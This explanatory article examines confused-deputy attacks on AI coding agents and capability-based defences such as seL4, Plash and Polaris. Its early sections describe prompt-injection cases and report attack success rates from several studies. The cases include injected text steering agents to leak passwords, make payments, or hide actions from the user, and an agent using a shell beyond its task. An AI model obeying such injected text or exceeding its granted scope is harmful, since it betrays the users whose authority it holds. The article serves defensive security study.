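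An attacker also needs to know less when the deputy is a language model. The Tymshare user had to learn the name "(SYSX)BILL" to designate that file. *Silent Egress* points out that someone attacking an agent doesn't need to know which interfaces it uses or how their parameters are formatted. The stranger can describe the target as "the user's saved passwords", and the agent will work out where Ana's browser keeps them.

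*Authorization Architectures* lists two differences from the operating-system case besides the form of the hostile request. The decision is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, and authority passes through a chain of people, companies, agents and services. In its example of such a chain, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The finance agent calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service pays. The service can verify who is calling but cannot detect that text in an email triggered the call. Hardy's compiler case involved no handover in which a restriction could be lost.

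These differences affect which fixes are possible. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the National Cyber Security Centre article by David C that called language models inherently confusable, says developers can mitigate the problem in a classical confused deputy but not in a language model. It contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'", so commands and data can't be separated in this way. Marking some of the text as data makes an attack harder, but the mark is just more text in the model's input.

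Mark Miller objected that Hardy's compiler was never confused, since it did exactly what its user asked, but "confused" is a better description of a language model.

### A mistaken deletion

Suppose Ana's agent compresses a file while the disk is nearly full, then deletes the original without checking the compressed copy, which is incomplete. Ana has lost data through a program that held more authority than it needed, but this is not a confused deputy case. Only Ana asked for anything, and she has every right to delete her own files, so Gallo's first condition, that the requester lacks the privilege, isn't met.

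Siu and colleagues have separate names for such failures. In *capability misuse*, the agent stays on its task but takes a step the task does not call for, as when a cooking agent looks up the user's medical records before suggesting recipes. In *task drift*, its whole course of action moves away from the request. Their example is an agent that is asked to order ingredients but starts shopping for cookware because the recipe recommends a particular pan.

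The pan purchase is close to the boundary between drift and injection. Siu and colleagues call it drift because no outside source told the agent to buy anything. If the manufacturer had planted the recommendation to steer shopping agents, the same purchase would look much more like an injection. The two cases differ in why the agent acted, which a log of its commands does not record.

Goel's small experiment measured both kinds of failure in an agent built on GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. With no attacker present, the agent used a shell in 4 of 10 runs of a task that required only reading and writing files. When a project file contained hostile instructions, the agent followed them in 9 of 10 runs. Tracking the source of every instruction might catch some of those nine failures, but it wouldn't prevent the four unnecessary uses of the shell, because the instructions in those runs came from the legitimate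 user.

### Permission to use a tool, and permission for the act

The local program sits between the model and the operating system, and developers often build it from a ready-made framework. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. The "capability gates" in the title are lists of the tools an agent may call, not capabilities in the sense of unforgeable references.

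Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes whether the agent may call a tool at all, such as one that issues refunds, from whether it may make a particular call, with a specific amount and recipient. By default, all three frameworks check whether the agent may call the tool, but none has a fixed check that decides whether the particular call is allowed and refuses it when that is uncertain.

LangChain, for instance, looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. This check accepts any correctly formatted account number, regardless of who owns the account. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and lets developers restrict the key it uses, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add approval steps to LangChain and LlamaIndex themselves. The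 audit covered only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool that changes the account where a merchant receives its money, and connected it to a mock version of the merchant's system. The test used fixed text in place of the output of a model that had followed hostile instructions. The text gave an attacker's account as the new one, and LangChain made the change.

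Mellafe Zuvic then placed a checking program, ScopeGate, between the model and the tools. It refuses a call unless the tool is on a list, the restricted arguments have approved values, any payment is below a ceiling, and, where the operator requires one, the call carries a key that guards against repeated payments. The same change of account failed because the attacker's account was not an approved value. The other tests gave these results:

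| Test | Unauthorised calls | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to evade the check | 48 | 0 |
| A model that adapted its attacks over 40 rounds | 29 | 0 |
| A payment agent under a realistic pretext | 10 | 0 |

ScopeGate also did not refuse any of the 10 legitimate calls. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple check for amounts above the ceiling does not catch.

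The program's own designer ran these small tests, and Mellafe Zuvic describes the result as containment and not a cure. The check also depends on an operator recording the approved values where no model output can alter them. It examines the values but not who chose them, so a refund below the ceiling to an approved customer goes through even if a hostile email prompted it. Hardy raised a similar objection to checking file names.

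The two questions are especially different for a coding agent because its main tool is a shell. Permission to use the shell covers every command Ana could type. An operator can list approved bank accounts much more easily than approved commands.

### How often agents follow injected text

Companion tests by Mellafe Zuvic covered 27 models. The injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60 per cent of the time and 15 flagship models 19 per cent, with wide variation in both groups. The pretext made a large difference. One model, Mistral Large, attempted the action in 3 per cent of trials when the injected request was crude and in 46 per cent when it was tied to the task.

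A large public competition with human attackers produced lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action *and* leave no sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent checking for urgent mail mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. About 3 per cent of all attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

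Real attackers would have had a harder job in one respect, because the participants could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so there was no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

*INFUSE* (October 2026) is a benchmark that tested models ranging from the old GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4. A language model judged 19.6 per cent of the attacks successful, while a mechanical check counted 15.4 per cent. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own attacks, tasks and models.

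### Will better training solve the problem?

Some developers expect training to reduce the problem over time, and results from recent models support them. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". A benchmark built from attacks in competitions like the one above gives an attacker up to 15 tries at each scenario. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures showing that the chance of at least one success was 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 1.0 per cent for that model on a newer version of the benchmark, and 0.1 per cent for a single try.

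Training a model to resist hostile text can also protect against misuse of the authority it has been granted. Limits on authority cannot block an action that the grant permits, so the model's resistance may be the only defence left.

The reply is that a low error rate does not limit what an attacker can do, partly because the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.1 per cent and n = 1,000, this is 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since some situations resist every attack, but an attacker can also choose among situations. As Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises those inboxes. *Authorization Architectures* argues that a failure rate of a few per cent may be acceptable when the result is poor text, but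 not when it is an irreversible act and the attacker can try again.

A more serious difficulty is that a measured rate describes the model and the attacks together. Opus 5, at 2.0 per cent in July, scored 4.8 per cent in September after the benchmark gained new scenarios and attacks, although other test settings changed as well. Anthropic's coding tests show a far larger jump. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68 per cent of those attempts succeeded. Its makers, the security company Gray Swan, then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks:

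| Attacks on Opus 5 in coding tasks | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, with a filter on what the agent reads | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic calls these conditions highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked. A separate safety filter also diverted many of the requests to the older Opus 4.8, though some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, but they show that 2.68 per cent was not an upper limit.

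Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, even as specific defences improve. A reader replied beneath the post that this has not been proved, and that some future kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader has a point, since David C also argues from how current models work and says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

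Agents in use today have to be bounded by limiting what they can reach. David C cites a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. Under this rule, once Ana's agent had opened notes.txt, it could do only what the stranger can do on her machine, which is nothing, so the passwords would be safe whatever the model produced next. The agent could still compress the 12 files before opening the notes, but it could not then mail her colleague the descriptions it had opened them for.

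## Capabilities: joining the name of a thing to the right to use it

A capability system limits what an agent can reach by starting it with access to nothing and then giving it only what its task needs. A capability both names a resource and authorises its holder to use it, so the system does not need to check which user a program runs as. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, traces the term to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn.

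### How a program comes to hold a capability

Most capability systems follow the *object-capability model*. An object, such as a running program, a file or a mail service, is code together with its private state. Objects can affect one another only by sending messages. To send a message, an object must hold a reference to the recipient, and that reference is the capability.

Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) lists three ways to get one:

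- *Creation*: an object that creates another receives a reference to it.
- *Endowment*: a new object starts with references that its creator gives it.
- *Transfer*: an object that already holds a reference sends it to another in a message.

Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already holds references to both of them. As Miller and Shapiro put it, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, none can ever form, because no object has the references needed to introduce them. One can find the most that a program could ever reach by drawing the references as arrows and seeing which objects they connect.

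This works only if programs have no other way to reach things. A C++ program can forge a reference by turning any number into a pointer. Miller and Shapiro also exclude ordinary Java, because its shared global variables let two objects communicate when neither holds a reference to the other.

### The compression task with 13 capabilities

Suppose Ana's computer runs a capability system. A small program she trusts searches her directories and starts the agent with 13 capabilities. Twelve each let the agent read one large file and replace it with a compressed copy. The thirteenth lets it send text to her colleague.

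The trusted program makes the mail capability by attenuation. It has full access to Ana's mail, and it creates a small object that stores this access along with the colleague's address. The object accepts only the text of a message. The agent receives a reference to the object but cannot change the address or extract the full mail access.

Suppose one of the 12 files contains a stranger's instruction to mail out Ana's saved passwords, and the model tries to follow it. The agent can't open the password file because it has no reference to it, and writing the file's name does not produce one. Hostile text could still lead the agent to misuse its 13 capabilities.

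The program that picks the files needs much more authority, since it must see the size and date of all 50,000 and be able to grant access to any of them. Here it can apply a fixed rule without using a language model. If Ana had asked the agent to compress "whatever I no longer need", a model would have to choose the files, and hostile text could influence its choice.

### Rows, columns and seven properties

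Access control lists and capabilities can look like two ways of storing the same information. In 1971 Butler Lampson described an *access matrix*, with a row for each subject and a column for each resource:

| | survey.csv | budget.csv | Saved passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Read, write | None | None |
| Colleague | Read | Read | None |
| Backup program | Read | Read | Read |

In Lampson's access matrix, each column is the access control list for one file, and each row is one subject's list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues argue that the matrix shows rights at a single moment, while a security system also needs rules for changing them. They therefore reject the conclusion, which many people have drawn, that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. Lampson suggested some rules for changing rights, but most people remember only the matrix.

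Access control lists and capabilities differ in three ways once rights can change. An access control list is attached to the file and refers to subjects, so subjects need a separate way to refer to the file, usually a shared set of names. Somebody also has to keep the names of subjects up to date, so these systems usually have a few lasting subjects, such as user accounts, instead of one for each running program. Finally, the power to change one entry in a list usually comes with the power to change them all. To let a helper program read survey.csv, the agent would need permission to edit that file's list, and could then add anyone else. With capabilities, it would pass the helper its own reference or one with fewer rights.

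Miller and colleagues define seven properties and use them to compare four models. Two of the models are common but incomplete pictures of capabilities. In one, capabilities are rows of the matrix, and in the other they are keys that people can copy and give to anyone.

| Property | Access control lists | Capabilities as rows | Capabilities as keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Designating a resource always conveys authority to use it | Impossible | Unspecified | No | Yes |
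| B. Subjects can create new subjects | Not in practice | In practice | Yes | Yes |
| C. The power to edit rights is grouped by subject, not by resource | Not in practice | In practice | Yes | Yes |
| D. Subjects must select the authority they use | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E. Resources can also be subjects | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
| F. Passing authority to someone requires access to them | Unspecified | Unspecified | No | Yes |
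| G. New resources can appear while the system runs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Least privilege requires dynamic subject creation (property B), so that a user can start a program with only part of the user's own authority, and dynamic resource creation (property G), so that the system can express a right to one newly created file.

Rajani and colleagues point out that only A is impossible in principle for access control lists. Designers could build a list-based system with the other six, but they have not. Phones partly provide B by giving each app its own identity, but they don't distinguish one run of an app from the next.

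### Why A and D matter for confused deputies

Property D, the absence of ambient authority, means that a program must choose which of its authorities to use each time it acts. In Hardy's story, the compiler could then use one key for its own records and the customer's key for the customer's output.

D allows a program to avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that it will. A customer can still name a file without having a key to it. If the compiler then tries every key it has until one works, it will open the billing file for the customer just as before. To prevent this, the compiler has to keep track of what each key is for.

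Property A, "no designation without authority", eliminates names that are separate from authority, as Hardy's repair did. The reference also arrives as part of the request, which determines what the compiler uses it for. Property A implies property D because every request then includes the authority it relies on. Miller and colleagues rate the prospects of avoiding confused deputies as "hopeless" without D and best with A.

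### The objection that capabilities spread

In 1984, Earl Boebert made an influential argument that a program cannot be confined, that is, stopped from leaking information or access, if anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. Suppose Bob handles secret files and Alice handles ordinary ones. Bob may read ordinary files but not write to them, since he could copy secrets into them. Alice has a capability to write to an ordinary file, and stores that capability in the file itself. Bob reads the file, takes out the capability, and uses it to write secrets where Alice can read them.

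Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject its assumption that a program can store a capability wherever it can store data. Most capability systems keep data and capabilities separate, so permission to read a file's data does not include permission to take capabilities from it, and Bob's attack fails. Under property F, Alice also needs a suitable reference to Bob before she can pass him anything. In the compression task, the mail capability carries only text, so the agent can send the colleague the contents of survey.csv but not the right to change it.

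Miller and Shapiro explain how to confine a new program from the start. In their example, Cassie wants to use Max's calculator on her financial data but doesn't trust Max. He supplies the code, and she supplies every reference the calculator starts with. A trusted part of the system called a *factory* guarantees that Max's package contains no references of its own, so the calculator has no way to send him her data. This would not work if Max offered the calculator as a service already running on his own computer, because Cassie could not tell what else it was connected to. A user has the same problem when their agent sends files to a model on a company's servers.

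In their reply to Boebert, Miller and Shapiro leave aside covert channels, through which a program might signal by varying how long it takes to respond. Boebert's attack also works if a capability is just a secret string of bits, since any channel that carries data can carry it. Many access tokens for online services are strings of this kind, so an agent that can read one can also put it in an email.

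### The objection that capabilities cannot be taken back

It is true that once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can remove it. But Alice does not have to give him direct access to Carol. David Redell described the alternative in 1974:

1. Alice creates a *forwarder*, which passes every message it receives to Carol, and a switch that controls it.
2. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch.
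3. To end Bob's access, she uses the switch, and the forwarder drops its reference to Carol.

Bob still has his capability to the forwarder, but it no longer does anything. If he passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access too.

In the compression task, Ana's trusted program could put a forwarder in front of each of the 12 files and turn off all the forwarders when the agent finishes. The agent would then lose its access immediately, unlike an agent with its own Unix account. Turning off the forwarders does not erase what the agent has read or recall messages it has sent. The scheme also fails if the object behind a forwarder ever gives out a direct reference to itself.

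Forwarders make it harder to find out who has access to a file. Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised file. Bob would not be on it, because he has permission to use only the forwarder. Habitat Chronicles admits that a capability's owner cannot know who ends up with it, but argues that access control lists only seem to show who has access, since people share passwords. It suggests giving each recipient a separate forwarder that logs its use. The log would show whose forwarder was misused, but not necessarily who used it.

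### Which attacks capabilities provably prevent

Rajani and colleagues tested the claims about confused deputies mathematically. They designed a very small programming language in which different parts of a program run for different parties, and gave it two sets of rules. The access control rules check each write when it happens. The capability rules stop a party from obtaining a write reference it is not allowed to use.

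Rajani and colleagues prove that access control allows everything the capability rules allow, and more. For instance, access control lets a program store a reference to a file it may not write to, which the capability rules forbid. The result supports Miller and colleagues' view that the two systems are not equivalent.

In exact form, their outcome test for confused deputy attacks works as follows. Let S be the set of resources the attacker wants to change. Let F(c, r) be the final contents of resource r when the attacker runs code c as part of the whole program, and A(c, r) its final contents when the attacker runs c alone. From a given starting state, the program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every c and every r in S, at least one of these holds:

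1. F(c, r) = F(c′, r) for every other code c′. The attacker makes no difference to r.
2. A(c″, r) = F(c, r) for some code c″. The attacker could have written the same contents directly.

Capabilities stop an attacker from supplying a forbidden target because anyone who could hand over a write reference to the billing file could also write to it directly, so condition 2 would hold. The table compares this attack with two in which the deputy already has the capability:

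| What the attacker supplies | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied data | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden target | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Contents that the deputy copies to a protected target | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A yes or no that decides which of two fixed values the deputy writes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

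Capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the computer's memory starts with a write capability to anything in S that the attacker cannot already write to, because the deputy then has no extra write authority for the attacker to exploit. This guarantee, like the others, exempts the parts of a program that programmers have endorsed. Rajani and colleagues say that such restrictions on initial capabilities make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes".

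This is a serious limitation for language-model agents. The 13 capabilities determine which files the agent can change and whom it can write to, but anything the agent reads may affect what it writes.

The last two columns of the table show Rajani and colleagues' alternative, which labels each value with the least trusted party that may have influenced it. The system refuses to write a value to a protected resource if the value's label is not trusted enough. Tracking only copied data has less overhead but misses the yes-or-no attack. Tracking every influence, including influence over which branch of the program runs, prevents all confused deputy attacks under their definition, but it also blocks some harmless programs, including one with no attacker.

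Full tracking achieves this by enforcing *information-flow integrity*, meaning that less trusted data cannot influence more trusted data. The test is to run the program from two starting states that differ only in what the attacker can write, with any attacker code in each. The protected contents must end up the same both times. Rajani and colleagues prove that integrity rules out confused deputy attacks, but not the reverse. For example, a program might copy an untrusted file into a protected one while no attacker code runs. The program violates integrity because a different untrusted file would have given a different result. It still passes the confused deputy test, which varies the attacker's code but not the starting state.

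The stranger's notes fall into this gap if they were on Ana's disk before the agent started. They count as part of a confused deputy attack only if we treat the stranger writing them as a step in the program.

### KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

Capability systems have been practical for decades. Key Logic developed one, KeyKOS, for IBM mainframes in the 1980s. KeyKOS regularly saved the state of the whole system, so programs could continue after a power failure. According to Habitat Chronicles, some programs ran for years, in a few cases even after their owners replaced the computer.

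KeyKOS inspired EROS, a capability system for ordinary processors. Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) found in *EROS* that the system's basic operations generally took about as long as similar ones in Linux, despite the common belief that capabilities made a system slow. Shapiro and Samuel Weber also formally proved that EROS's method of confinement works.

The most thoroughly verified capability system is seL4, a *microkernel*, meaning it leaves services such as file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs. It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for mainstream systems (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). Its capabilities refer to small pieces of the machine, such as a page of memory or a channel between two programs. A program can derive a weaker capability from one it holds, pass it on, and later revoke it.

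In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code matches its specification. That proof covered 8,500 lines of C and took 200,000 lines and 11 person-years. Later proofs show that a program cannot change another's data without authorisation (integrity), learn its information (confidentiality), or interfere with its access to resources (availability). According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009.

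The proofs do not cover every version of seL4 or all of its code. Heiser notes that they apply only to a single processor core, assume the hardware works correctly, and do not rule out leaks through timing. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the proof of confidentiality now also covers 64-bit Arm processors. It also announces version 17.0.0, which fixes security problems in code outside the proofs, including several that Anthropic reported.

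A proof about the kernel also cannot show that users have handed out capabilities sensibly. If Ana gave the agent a capability to her password file and another to send mail anywhere, seL4 would correctly let it mail the passwords to a thief. Heiser writes that seL4 is "not prone to confused deputy attacks" because it has no ambient authority. That claim is fair for Hardy's kind of attack, in which the attacker names a forbidden target, but Rajani and colleagues' results show that it is too strong in general.

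### Why mainstream systems kept access control lists

The car maker NIO has used seL4 in production vehicles since 2024, and seL4 also runs in drones and national security systems. These are mostly specialised machines whose makers control much of the software. Heiser says all mainstream operating systems still use access control lists.

The main reason seems to be the difficulty of replacing existing programs. In a 1999 mailing-list message, *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*, Linux developer Ted Ts'o explained that in a pure capability system, the calls that open, delete and rename files must each take a capability as an extra argument. He thought this was good for security, but it would break compatibility with existing Unix programs, and the ability to reuse those programs was one reason Linux had spread so fast. A compatibility layer could run them, but without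 any of the benefits of capabilities.

Coding agents have the same problem, because they are useful largely because they can run existing compilers, search tools and test programs. One could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4 and give that machine only a few capabilities. This would protect everything outside the machine, but each command inside it would still have all the authority of the user it ran as.

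### POSIX capabilities and file descriptors

Linux "capabilities", based on a draft of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, divide root's powers into a fixed set of flags. They are not capabilities in the sense used here. A process with the flag CAP_CHOWN, for example, can change the owner of any file on the system. The flag doesn't designate a file, and the process doesn't select the flag when making a request, so POSIX capabilities lack properties A and D. They also lack property G, because new files don't get their own flags. No combination of flags could limit an agent to Ana's 12 files.

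File descriptors are much closer to capabilities, because a descriptor both identifies an open file and lets the process use it. The process cannot forge one by making up a number, because the kernel looks up the number in that process's own table of open files. A descriptor can also refer to a pipe leading to another process, which can forward or filter the data.

Miller and colleagues find that file descriptors differ from capabilities in one important way, because access control lists govern the sockets through which processes pass descriptors to one another. File permissions therefore partly determine whether a descriptor can spread. A process that receives a descriptor also keeps its own ambient authority, which FreeBSD's Capsicum removes. Miller and Shapiro give the example of cat, which copies its input to its output. When the shell opens both files for it, cat needs only the two descriptors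 but still runs with all the user's authority.

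## Shells and desktops that grant only the files a command names

A command line contains much of the information needed to limit a program's authority. If Ana types "gzip survey.csv", she has named the file she wants to compress. A shell could treat that name as permission for gzip to use the file, and withhold access to everything else in her account.

### Opening files before the program starts

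Unix shells already come close to this when they redirect input and output. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways of copying a file:

    cp survey.csv copy.csv
    cat < survey.csv > copy.csv

The cp program opens the files by name, using Ana's authority. With cat, the shell opens them and passes cat only the descriptors. If the kernel took away all of Ana's authority once both programs had loaded, cp would fail and cat would finish the copy. Miller and Shapiro find it ironic that people describe only the check against the user's account, which cp relies on, as Unix's access control system, although descriptors are more precise.

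With redirection, though, cat still runs with Ana's user ID, and the method suits only programs that read one stream and write another. A compiler, for example, may need to open dozens of files by name.

### How Plash runs a command

Plash, which Mark Seaborn developed in the mid-2000s, takes the user's authority away from ordinary Linux programs but lets them go on opening files by name. Its name originally stood for "the principle of least authority shell". Seaborn (2005), in *RFS*, asked for a sponsor to bring it into Debian, and explained that it needed no changes to the kernel. If Ana types "cat survey.csv" in Plash, the following happens:

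1. The shell builds a private file tree for this one command. The tree contains survey.csv at its usual path, marked read-only, and a few system directories that most programs need. The directory /home/ana appears in the tree too, but it holds only what leads to survey.csv.
2. The shell starts cat under a fresh, randomly chosen user ID that owns none of Ana's files. It also uses *chroot*, a call that changes which directory a process treats as the top of the file system, to confine cat to a directory that is almost empty.
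3. When cat opens "survey.csv", the C library, the standard code through which programs make such requests, would normally pass the call to the kernel. Plash's modified library sends it as a message through a *socket*, a two-way channel between processes, to a file server that Plash runs on the same machine.
4. The file server looks for the name in the private tree. If the tree contains it, the server opens the real file and sends the descriptor back through the socket. Otherwise the request fails.
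5. From then on cat reads through the descriptor, directly from the kernel, so Plash usually doesn't slow it down.

The protection does not depend on the modified library. A hostile program can bypass the library and call the kernel directly, but Seaborn pointed out to a Debian developer that it would then have access to only a couple of files, one of them the program loader. The library keeps ordinary programs working. The fresh user ID stops commands from interfering with one another. Savannah's *Plash*, the project's summary page, describes a version that ran every command as the same user, "nobody".

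Directories need different treatment from files because a program with a real descriptor for a directory could use it to escape its chroot, as Seaborn's *Plash 1.10* (2005) explains. The server therefore keeps the real directory, and the program gets a dummy descriptor that refers to an empty device. The modified library records which directory the dummy represents and sends the server a request whenever the program uses it.

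This design added maintenance work. The source package for Plash included 13 megabytes of C library source, compared with 200 kilobytes for Plash itself. The Debian developer objected that a private copy of the library would have the same security holes as the main one and would have to be fixed separately. Seaborn accepted this, but argued that running programs with far more authority than they need was the bigger problem.

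### The compression task in Plash

Leonard, in *New toy*, tried out the syntax, which looks much like that of an ordinary shell:

| Command | What the program can do |
|---|---|
| `cat text` | Read the file "text" |
| `rm text` | Read the file, so the deletion fails with "Permission denied" |
| `rm => text` | Change or delete the file |
| `make 'all' + => .` | Change anything in the current directory |

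An arrow grants write access to the files after it. A plus sign introduces files that the program may use but does not receive as arguments. Quotation marks show that "all" is an instruction to `make` and not a file name.

In this notation, Ana's search for large files and the compression of one of them might look like this:

    find . -size '+10M' -mtime '+6'
    gzip => reports/survey.csv + => reports/survey.csv.gz

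(The second condition in the search matches files unchanged for at least seven full days.) The compression command gets very little access beyond what it needs. It can replace survey.csv with a compressed copy but cannot delete the files next to it, which an agent with its own Unix account could do. But Ana has to know that gzip will create a file with a new name. If she typed only the first half of the command, gzip could not write its output.

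Plash gives the search command more access than it needs. The command needs only names, sizes and dates, but read access in Plash includes the files' contents. Plash also cannot limit the mailing step to one message to one address. When an admirer called network access innocuous, Seaborn replied that programs can use it to send spam, attack other systems and receive instructions. A mail program under Plash could not read Ana's passwords, but it could send the list to anybody.

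Sharing the X server, the program that draws windows on Linux desktops, left another gap. Leonard started a file manager with read-only access to a project folder, and it could not delete anything. But it shared the X server with his ordinary file manager and could have sent that copy a command to delete everything, which would have made the ordinary file manager a confused deputy.

### A file chooser that grants access

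People who use graphical programs rarely name files on a command line. They start the program and then choose a file from a dialog box. By March 2006, Seaborn no longer regarded the shell as Plash's main interface, and much of the later work went into a *powerbox*, a file chooser that gives the program access to the file the user picks. The idea came from CapDesk, a desktop for programs written in the capability language E.

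An ordinary file chooser is part of the application, which can already open any file the user can. A powerbox runs as a separate, trusted process. When the user selects File and then Open, the application calls the powerbox, which opens a window where the user picks a file. The powerbox then gives the application the file's name and access to that file only. Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers*, explains that this separation lets the system distinguish the user's requests from the application's, because only the user can enter a name into the powerbox.

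His example is a downloaded spreadsheet that takes over the spreadsheet program Gnumeric through a bug. If Gnumeric has all of the user's authority, the spreadsheet can read the user's login keys and send them to its author. Under Plash, it can damage the file it came from and request a powerbox. It can't choose which file the powerbox suggests, so the user would have to find and select the keys with no apparent reason to do so.

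Seaborn contrasts the powerbox with dialog boxes that ask whether a program may open a file, which he thinks train people to press "OK" every time. The powerbox adds no question because the user has to pick a file anyway. Seaborn's *ANNOUNCE* (2006) gives a command that starts the drawing program Inkscape with no access to the home directory. Inkscape then gets access to each file the user opens. *Plash 1.16 released* (Seaborn, 2006) reports that the powerbox also worked with Firefox and Gnumeric. It still depended on the screen being secure, and Seaborn called the X Window System "a big can of worms".

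### Polaris on Windows XP

Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006), in *Polaris*, applied the same ideas at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories to existing Windows programs. Polaris changes neither Windows nor the applications, only how an application starts. The user first sets up a "pet", a version of an application such as Excel that runs in its own restricted Windows account. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, Polaris does three things:

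1. It copies the spreadsheet into a folder that the restricted account can use.
2. It starts a synchronizer, which has the user's permissions and keeps the copy and the original the same.
3. It starts Excel in the restricted account.

A virus in the spreadsheet can ruin that spreadsheet but cannot read the user's other documents or change the startup folder. When the user opens another file from within Excel, Polaris replaces Excel's dialog box with a powerbox.

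Copying the file avoids two problems with adding the restricted account to the original's access control list. Programs such as Word create temporary files next to the document, so they would need write access to the whole folder, and users often lack permission to change the lists on shared network drives. Copying also helps when the machine crashes. The restricted account never had permission to change the original, only the authority to do so through the synchronizer, and that authority ends when the synchronizer stops. An edited access control list would stay as it was until somebody corrected it.

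From June 2005, 15 people in Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, 10 elsewhere in the company and some outsiders used an early version. Stiegler and colleagues report that most were hardly aware of it. One executive worked for several days before anyone told him that his machine had been changed. Several users ran into viruses, and the damage they reported stayed within the pet's account. These results are encouraging, but they come from the developers, who had no comparison group and don't report how many attacks occurred.

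DeWitt and Kuljis (2006), in *Aligning usability and security*, tested the early version of Polaris and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their participants had trouble, especially with decisions about security, and knowingly gave up protection to finish their work faster. Polaris made this easy because each file's menu offered the ordinary "Open" as well as "OpenSafe". The two accounts are compatible, since users don't notice Polaris when double-clicking is enough, but have difficulty when they must choose between protected and unprotected ways of doing something.

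The next version, in June 2006, still had gaps:

- It did not limit network access, so a virus could send the open document to a competitor.
- It coped badly with spreadsheets that refer to other spreadsheets, because the user had designated only the first.
- Many games and the encryption program PGP did not work.
- Windows let any program send commands to any other program's window, much as on Leonard's desktop. Polaris now blocked this, but the block interfered with copying and pasting text until the developers found a workaround.

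Hewlett-Packard had no plans at the time to turn Polaris into a product.

### SHILL: scripts with contracts

Plash and Polaris limit one program at a time, but office chores often need a script that runs many programs, each with different needs. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) presents a language for writing such scripts, with a prototype for the FreeBSD operating system.

SHILL has two kinds of script. An *ambient* script runs with the user's authority, and can turn file names into capabilities, but can do little else except pass them to other scripts. A *capability-safe* script does the real work and can use only the capabilities it receives. Each function that such a script offers comes with a *contract*, which states what the function needs and what it may do with it. For the search step of the compression task, a contract modelled on one by Moore and colleagues could read:

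    provide find_large :
      {cur : dir(+contents, +lookup, +stat, +path) ∨ file(+stat, +path),
       out : file(+append)} → void;

Here "cur" is the place to search, either a directory or (∨) a single file. In a directory, the function may list the contents, look up each entry, read its size and date (+stat) and learn its path. The capabilities it gets from those lookups carry the same rights. The function may also add lines to the output file "out", and it returns nothing. The contract does not include +read, so the function can't read any of the 50,000 files, a limit that Plash could not express.

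SHILL enforces the contract while the script runs. It wraps each capability in a proxy that checks every operation. If the function tries to read a file's contents, SHILL stops the script and reports which part broke the contract.

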